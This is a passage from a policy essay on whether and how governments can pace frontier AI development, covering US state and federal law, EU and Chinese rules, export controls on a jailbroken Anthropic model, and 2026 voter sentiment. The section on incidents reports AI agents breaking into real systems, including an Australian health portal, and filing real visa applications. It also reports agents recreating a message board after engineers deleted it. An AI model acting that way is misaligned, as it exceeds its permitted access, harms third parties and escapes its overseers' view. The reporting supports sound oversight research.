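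Two other Californian bills, both from 2025, concern the people who would check developers' work. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and would have given developers with a certificate some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to get Congress to block them. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing these laws, then shortened it to five years and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband grants. On 1 July the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the support for state regulation, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears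 Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* that House leaders were considering attaching it to the annual defence bill that autumn. That attempt also failed. Veto players have thus blocked a federal ban on state laws, much as they have blocked a federal safety law for developers.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order cannot repeal one. To override a state law, the administration needs either a statute from Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

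Pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws without a court ruling, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the cost of the old law since they passed it, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason. The White House's influence is easier to see in Utah. In February, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state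 senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

### Are many rule-makers better than one?

The classic argument for letting state laws vary comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent that a single state can try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the congressional draft of June 2026 as a way to turn leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. But the sponsors copied these laws before anybody could have learned much from them. California's had been in force for five months, New York's had not yet taken effect, and the first audits in Illinois were more than a year away.

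The better argument for the states is that they provide a back-up. California's reporting duty applied throughout 2026, while Congress debated whether to create one. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, there would have been no such duty at either level. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act, warning that the industry would use the preemption to get state measures struck down in court.

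Industry groups reply that companies cannot follow so many sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The number of laws also says little about the burden on frontier developers, because most of the laws cover issues such as child safety or biased software. The frontier laws overlap more than they conflict. California normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident and New York gives 72 hours, so a company that meets New York's deadline will usually meet California's too.

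A harder objection is that one state can bind the whole nation. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a Californian rule about training affects customers in Texas who never voted for the Californian legislature. American law tolerates a good deal of this. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. To address this problem, the June draft would have let only Congress regulate how models are built, while states could still regulate how people use them. Floor preemption gives up that division and raises a new difficulty, since somebody has to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one.

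The state frontier laws require documents, reports and audits. These could help a government decide on the pace of development later, but none of the laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models.

### Europe and China

The European Union started earlier and took longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act then needed a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments, meaning at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, legislators added a chapter on such models. France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken that chapter late in the talks. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and duties for general-purpose models began a year later, though the Commission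 could not enforce them until August 2026.

The Union was quicker to postpone its rules. High-risk uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants, were due to come under the Act's detailed duties in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the change became law on 27 July, days before the deadline. The duties will now begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. As the deadline approached, every veto player stood to lose from inaction, which had not been true for most of the original negotiation.

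| Decision | First public text | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU postponement of high-risk duties | November 2025 | In force July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | In force January 2026 | 12 months |
| China's rules on generative AI | April 2023 | In force August 2023 | 4 months |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft of June 2026 | Still in committee in December 2026 | 6 months so far |

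China can regulate AI quickly, but mainly through rules that government agencies issue themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. Companies and scholars had objected to the draft, and the final version was softer. It replaced a duty to guarantee accurate training data with a duty to take steps towards it, and it exempted research and any model that a company does not offer to the public. A general AI law has moved more slowly. The government included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025.

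A state with one dominant veto player can also make mistakes quickly. In December 2023 China's games regulator published draft limits on spending in online games. Shares in Tencent, the country's largest games company, fell by about 12% in a day, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website the following month.

Chinese leaders have acted quickly to control what AI services tell the public, but have shown little wish to slow the technology. The 2023 rules do not cover training or internal use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and similar products by 2027.

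Britain is a democracy with the same gap between being able to act and wanting to. Labour won a large parliamentary majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but two years later the government had not introduced a bill. No veto player was holding one up, but ministers seem to have worried more about investment and relations with Washington.

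### Fast decisions and their costs

Congress can also act quickly. In September 2026 senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill of nearly 500 pages to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026), and Trump said he would sign it. Senators had negotiated for a long time before introducing the bill, so the process took longer than these dates suggest. Still, the bill needed approval from the same two chambers and the same president as the FRONTIER Act. The difference was that enough members of both parties, and Trump, preferred the new policy to the old one. If the law affects the pace of AI at all, it will probably increase it by making electricity easier to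 supply to data centres.

Some members thought the House had moved too fast. The Senate had skipped its committees, and Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, complained that such a complex bill reached the House floor as "take it or leave it", without the usual hearings. *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the Rules Committee rejected every amendment. *Opposition to permitting bill mounts as House takes up job act* (Lundquist) describes one of the provisions critics wanted to change, a 45-day limit on objections by Native American tribes to agency decisions about historic sites. Hearings give people whom a law would harm a chance to explain that harm before it passes.

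The FRONTIER Act also supports the argument for slow procedure. Its sponsors wrote their June draft before the attack on Hugging Face, and Trahan's November version expands incident reporting and adds duties on recursive self-improvement. If Congress had passed the July text at once, the law would have blocked new state duties on audits and incidents just as legislators were learning what those duties should cover. The Europeans likewise had time to add general-purpose models to their Act. But while each legislature deliberated, it placed no corresponding duties on developers, so delay is cautious only if little can go wrong in the meantime.

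The executive branch can act much faster than Congress. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It published no draft for comment, and the rules took effect in stages over the next two weeks. The department could do this because Congress had given it broad powers over exports in a 2018 law. But it also made errors that consultation might have caught. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a chip that stayed just below one of the limits, and the department took a year to close that gap. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which the department did not address until 16 November 2026.

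In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to AI models themselves, restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the company refused a request to withdraw them. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic then shut off public access worldwide because it could not block only foreign users. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), officials first wanted a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The Commerce Department lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after about two weeks.

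This government decision stopped the use of a frontier model within days, which no bill in Congress had come close to doing. It fits Tsebelis's prediction that officials have more freedom when legislators cannot agree. But companies had no published standard to follow. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". A legal technology firm sued because its developers in Canada had lost access, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Trahan said there was "no law" and "no process".

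Congresswoman Lori Trahan's July bill would have kept federal officials' power to act quickly but required them to follow a procedure. According to a summary from her office (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), officials could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, which a developer could challenge at a hearing and in court. The 2022 export controls similarly rested on powers that Congress had debated years before officials needed to use them quickly. Congress has not yet passed such a law for AI models.

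## What can a government see and order today?

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law on frontier models, so both governments must rely on their existing offices and powers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding test for whether such powers amount to control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the result, all while this can still change the outcome. They must also have something to lose if they fail to act. Under this test, somebody who can only issue a warning or publish a report does not have control.

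### The offices that test models

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public office that examines frontier models.

| Office | Staff | Money | Access to models before release | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | Yes, where companies agree | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A few dozen | $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Yes, where companies agree | None |
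| EU AI Office | About 125, many of them not working on safety (2025) | About €9 million for outside help with safety testing (2025 tender) | Limited | Yes, since August 2026, for models on the EU market |

The British institute has the most money for testing but no legal right to see anything, though in practice companies let it in. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the institute, the American government, several private groups and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards of the company's Fable 5 model in the weeks before its launch. Companies get expert testing and official goodwill from such arrangements, but they can decide which version of a model the testers see and for how long.

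CAISI's pre-release evaluations also rest on voluntary agreements and concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CIO Dive reported that CAISI's parent agency announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 6 May 2026 and later took the announcement down.

The White House was considering whether to require government clearance before some releases, according to National Law Review (2026), and the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Trump instead chose a voluntary scheme, set out in an order he signed on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier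 models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order says that nothing in this scheme authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Officials met the leading companies in August to settle how the scheme would work, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that they did not publish the resulting framework and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

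The NSA's tests measure only cyber capabilities. They would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at AI research, although such a model could do more than any other to speed up AI development.

The EU AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used or will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, which may be before training ends. But the AI Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The EU's legal power is therefore mainly over models already on the market, while the UK government sees unreleased models only because developers agree to show them.

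All these offices compete with the companies for staff. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000.

### Learning of an incident months later

Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training and evaluation, so tests before release would not have caught them. Governments learned of several from the developers.

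The online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was breached in June 2026. OpenAI knew of the breach in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. For roughly three months, Australian officials had no report from the company prompting them to look for the weakness, check whether anybody's records were exposed and warn the people affected. In the meantime, an intruder could have found and used the same weakness. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the part of the delay after OpenAI knew, which lasted between ten and forty days.

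The rest of the delay is harder to remove by law, because companies do not always understand what their own systems are doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI later rebuilt the affected service and deleted the agents' message board, but the agents set up another within days of the evaluations resuming.

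The American reporting laws might not have helped Australia. California's SB 53 defines a critical incident mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, and developers report to California. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models fits the case better. Developers that sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but they report it to the AI Office, not to the foreign government whose website was breached.

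Prompt disclosure can also help people other than the victim. After OpenAI disclosed its incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had apparently not run such a search before.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test, disclosed by Anthropic in October, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems, but Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

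The White House then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported on the administration's plans in mid-October, when a mandatory duty was still only under consideration.

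### Inspectors inside the companies

Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators would address part of this problem. These outside experts, from an organisation such as METR, would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. No government office has this kind of access to training and internal use.

Amodei cited bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent. Karpf objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that banks listen to them because the government can impose very large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI companies do, they are paying their own inspectors, but if someone else pays them much less, the evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at the company whose models they are examining. He expects something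 like the relationship between Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that at most laboratories today an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They are more hopeful about starting with voluntary measures, though, because banks first agreed to supervision and legislators later made it binding. They propose that each company start by publishing how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it, which the company can do without anyone else's consent.

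Governments have stronger inspection powers in other industries. An American slaughterhouse cannot legally sell meat without federal inspection, so the government can close the plant by withdrawing its inspectors. But legal power does not help if officials are slow to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, who had ample authority but did not make the bank fix these problems in time.

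Embedded evaluators would make problems easier to detect, and they could challenge a company's decisions with better information. Stopping the company would still depend on whom the evaluators could tell and what that person could order.

### What a president can order

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew every few years, lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of others. It also lets him allocate materials and facilities, but to control a material's distribution in the civilian market he must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence. The law is meant to get things made, and nothing in it plainly lets the president forbid a training run, though he might try to stretch the allocation power to divert chips from one.

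The act also allows the government to collect information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term in January 2025. A later president could try to restore the reporting requirement without a new statute, and it would cover training as well as release.

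The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Those transactions might include selling foreigners access to a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Congress barred the use of IEEPA against "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers. The act is also a poor basis for rules on an American company that trains a model at home for American customers.

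Export-control law has proved the most powerful of the three. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). The department can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence, without a draft rule or comment period. Just Security reports that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

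### The eighteen days of Fable 5

Commerce imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through one of these letters, sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, and within hours the company shut down both models worldwide.

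R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why the letter, which on paper restricted only foreigners, worked as a worldwide recall. New users of a cloud service give an email address but not their nationality, anyone can disguise their location with commercial software, and no technical barrier can separate a foreign engineer in San Francisco from the colleague at the next desk.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce cut off foreigners from every country under a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China. It also casts doubt on whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the customer never receives the weights or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

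The department could reply that access to a model eventually gives away the technology, because foreign laboratories use "distillation", training their own model on another model's answers. The law review has a good answer, which is that programmers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

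Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more favourable to the government. He thinks export law clearly covers model weights and arguably covers dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but he too doubts that it covers all remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members also doubted that existing law covered all of it.

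The dispute ended before any court had settled the matter. Commerce first allowed Anthropic to give the models to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It dropped the licence requirement altogether after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

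The government showed that it could stop a model and reverse the decision. It did worse at detecting the problem and gave the company little chance to challenge the finding. American officials had helped test the safeguards before the launch, but the warning reportedly came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government had no procedure for deciding who was right, and it took no action against GPT-5.5.

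The letter also had little to do with the pace of AI development. It cut off customers, but Anthropic's American employees could still use the models and train new ones. If it slowed research at all, that was because it locked out foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that some of those researchers might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic also obeyed at once, even though it called the order a misunderstanding. A company that kept its model running and went to court would have been a harder test of the government's power.

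### What the courts might not allow

A rule that slowed every developer would need a firmer legal basis than a letter to a single developer. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. In February 2026 the court held that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on this doctrine. A general limit on AI training would invite the same objection if it were based on a law from 1950 or 1977 that never mentions AI.

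Judges also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, as they generally had since 1984. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, including what powers it gives an agency. Congress can still explicitly authorise an agency to keep adjusting the definition of a frontier model, and courts should respect that.

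Export controls are a partial exception. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge agencies in court. A company therefore has to show that the department went entirely beyond its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it made a poor decision.

The constitutional argument most likely to succeed is about free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an encryption case, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. It is unclear whether this extends to model weights, which a machine produces and no person can read. A developer that wants to publish weights or a research paper has a better claim than one that wants to run a data centre, so the courts may give the most protection to publication, which nobody can undo.

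Free speech protections can also limit what a government can make companies disclose. In 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, because those parts probably compelled the companies to express opinions. A duty to report training runs or security breaches should be easier to defend because the information is more factual. A duty to publish an assessment of whether a company's own model might cause a catastrophe is more open to challenge, since such an assessment is closer to an opinion.

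### May rivals agree to slow down?

If a government lacks the power to slow the companies, the companies could try to slow down together, as Amodei's second step proposes, but antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading laboratories to release weaker models, or to delay releases, looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

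A good motive is not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Each company is free to slow down or admit evaluators on its own, and courts are fairly tolerant of technical safety standards that competitors write together. An agreement to test every model for the ability to copy itself would therefore carry much less legal risk than an agreement not to train a larger model before next summer, though the second is closer to what pacing requires.

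The companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter stating its enforcement intentions, but such a letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act offers more protection. After certain findings about national defence, it allows companies to make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they act on those agreements. The government used this provision during the Covid pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it to restrain production would be new and would require a willing administration.

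In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agreed to slow down together would also be limiting competition among themselves, and perhaps keeping their prices up. Supervision by officials reduces that danger. Without it, outsiders would find the agreement as hard to check as the companies' other promises.

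### Brussels can order a recall

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers over AI developers of any government in the West. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the AI Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

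The fine may not deter companies that invest on the present scale. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Losing the European market would probably hurt more than the fine. The Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and a hearing before fining it, so the first four months are little evidence of how firmly it will enforce the rules. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

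The Commission's orders apply to the European market. The Commission could make a Californian company withdraw a model from Europe, but the company could continue to train and use it at home. Such an order would therefore affect the pace of the company's AI development only indirectly, through the pressure of lost sales.

### The White House Accord

iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, sets out what the six companies promised in the White House Accord of 29 September. They will introduce strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, set up teams to run them, work with independent outside auditors, and appoint an independent committee to oversee those teams. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding".

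Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's new term for AI, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), among its vice-chairs and reports that the force has 120 days to write recommendations. Its questions include whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

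Clayton has described the government as "the cop on the beat", and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force has less power than this language implies, because Congress has so far given it none. After the visa incident, Clayton told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. Companies have good reasons to comply with a senior official's request, especially after what happened to Fable 5, but refusing would not break any rule of the Force's. The Justice Department set up its own task force in the autumn. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as coordinating enforcement, protecting American AI from misuse and supporting innovation.

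The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the independent committees meet by then to review compliance. Each company chooses its own auditor, and each committee is part of the company's own board.

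The promises might still have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and already does over false claims about AI products. If a company falsely announced that an independent auditor was monitoring its models, the FTC could treat the announcement as deception. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an auditor, received a bad report and carried on training.

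## Do voters want slower AI, and does their wish reach policy?

Congress would find it easier to give officials the powers they now lack if voters were asking for slower AI, and many voters say they want it. In September 2026, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing "too fast", according to CityNews.

That question involved no trade-off, but one from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy foundation, did. In April and May 2025, they asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or hurry development even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

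In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It found that 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute itself campaigns for such limits on development. The 64% includes both people who would wait and people who would never allow it, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban.

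### How the wording changes the answer

Support for SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, varied with how pollsters described it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians three times that summer and found between 59% and 70% in support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told its respondents about a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for start-ups, and companies that might leave and take jobs with them. It found 28% in support and 46% against. Support for safety rules evidently falls when a poll describes their drawbacks, even if it exaggerates them.

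Rivalry with China has a less predictable effect on public opinion. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a majority must want both a US lead and rules that might reduce it. In a national poll by the AI Policy Institute in 2024, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made caution sound like a defence against rivals. Pollsters could test the effect more fairly by asking two random halves of one sample the same question and mentioning China in only one version.

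### What the midterms were about

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the elections of 3 November 2026, along with the Senate majority. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, which together make the widely quoted 56%.

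Accounts differ on what the 56% were talking about. Crowell & Moring say it was "AI and data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin say it was data centres alone, and CBS News, in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), says it was "AI data centers". If voters were thinking of the buildings, their answer is weak evidence of how fast they want models to improve.

It was not the main issue either. The AP Voter Poll, which Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes as a survey of about 80,000 voters, also found that about a quarter of voters considered the issue "crucial". Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* notes that this was well below the shares for corruption and the cost of living, and concludes that data centres did not motivate voters particularly strongly. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology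 policy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling the midterms an AI election was "wish-casting" and that voters were judging Trump and his economy.

Some of the hostility to data centres comes from high electricity bills, although data centres are only one cause of those bills. Associated Press' *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms Over 2026* (2025) explains that utilities are also paying to modernise the grid and protect it from extreme weather. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs.

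Few people, then, volunteered AI itself as the reason. But CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. People who dislike AI may be readier to object to the noise and water use. Still, the vote was not on the pace of AI, since someone who wants cheaper electricity could be satisfied by a data centre that pays for its own power station.

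The winners' promises divide in the same way, between AI models and data centres. Crowell & Moring summarise three winners' proposals about models. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and to create an independent safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now represent San Francisco in the House, proposes national safety standards with independent verification. James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, campaigned on data centres, and Congress could adopt his whole plan without restricting any training runs. The plan covers who pays for the grid, how much water data centres use and whether towns can refuse them, according to Tom's Guide's *Here's what James Talarico, Abdul El-Sayed and other US midterm election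 winners*.

### Forty votes out of forty-one

Voters had a more direct say in local ballots. The most often cited count comes from Ballotpedia, a non-profit encyclopedia of American elections. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, reports Ballotpedia's figures for 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

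Some later accounts wrongly reported this as 40 or more restrictions passed. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, counted differently and put the restrictive side ahead in 44 of the 45 contests with complete results. Its report, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), lists Ballotpedia among its sources, so the figure is not independent confirmation.

The 27 approved measures differ greatly in strength:

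| Type of measure | Number approved |
|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 |
| Partial ban, often on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| New zoning rules | 2 |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |

Residents forced most of these votes. As of September, 31 of the 38 measures on the ballot had qualified by petition, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). No state held a statewide vote. Campaigners in Ohio sought a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts but did not collect the required 413,487 signatures in time, and are now aiming for November 2027.

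State governments have been less consistent. Maine's legislature voted to pause data-centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, as MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* records. In November, Maine voters passed local moratoria anyway.

Texas matters most because of its size. In the summer, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had called the state the "epicenter of AI development", told regulators to hold up data-centre projects until they had made sure that the projects were not raising Texans' electricity bills (Levy (2026), *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics of data centres*). He also said that the state would stop issuing new permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Public Citizen, an advocacy group, then found that the state was still issuing some, and the state had to shut down its automatic permit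 system. Gina Hinojosa, who called Abbott's pause one "in name only", beat him in November and has promised a moratorium.

### Does blocking a data centre slow AI?

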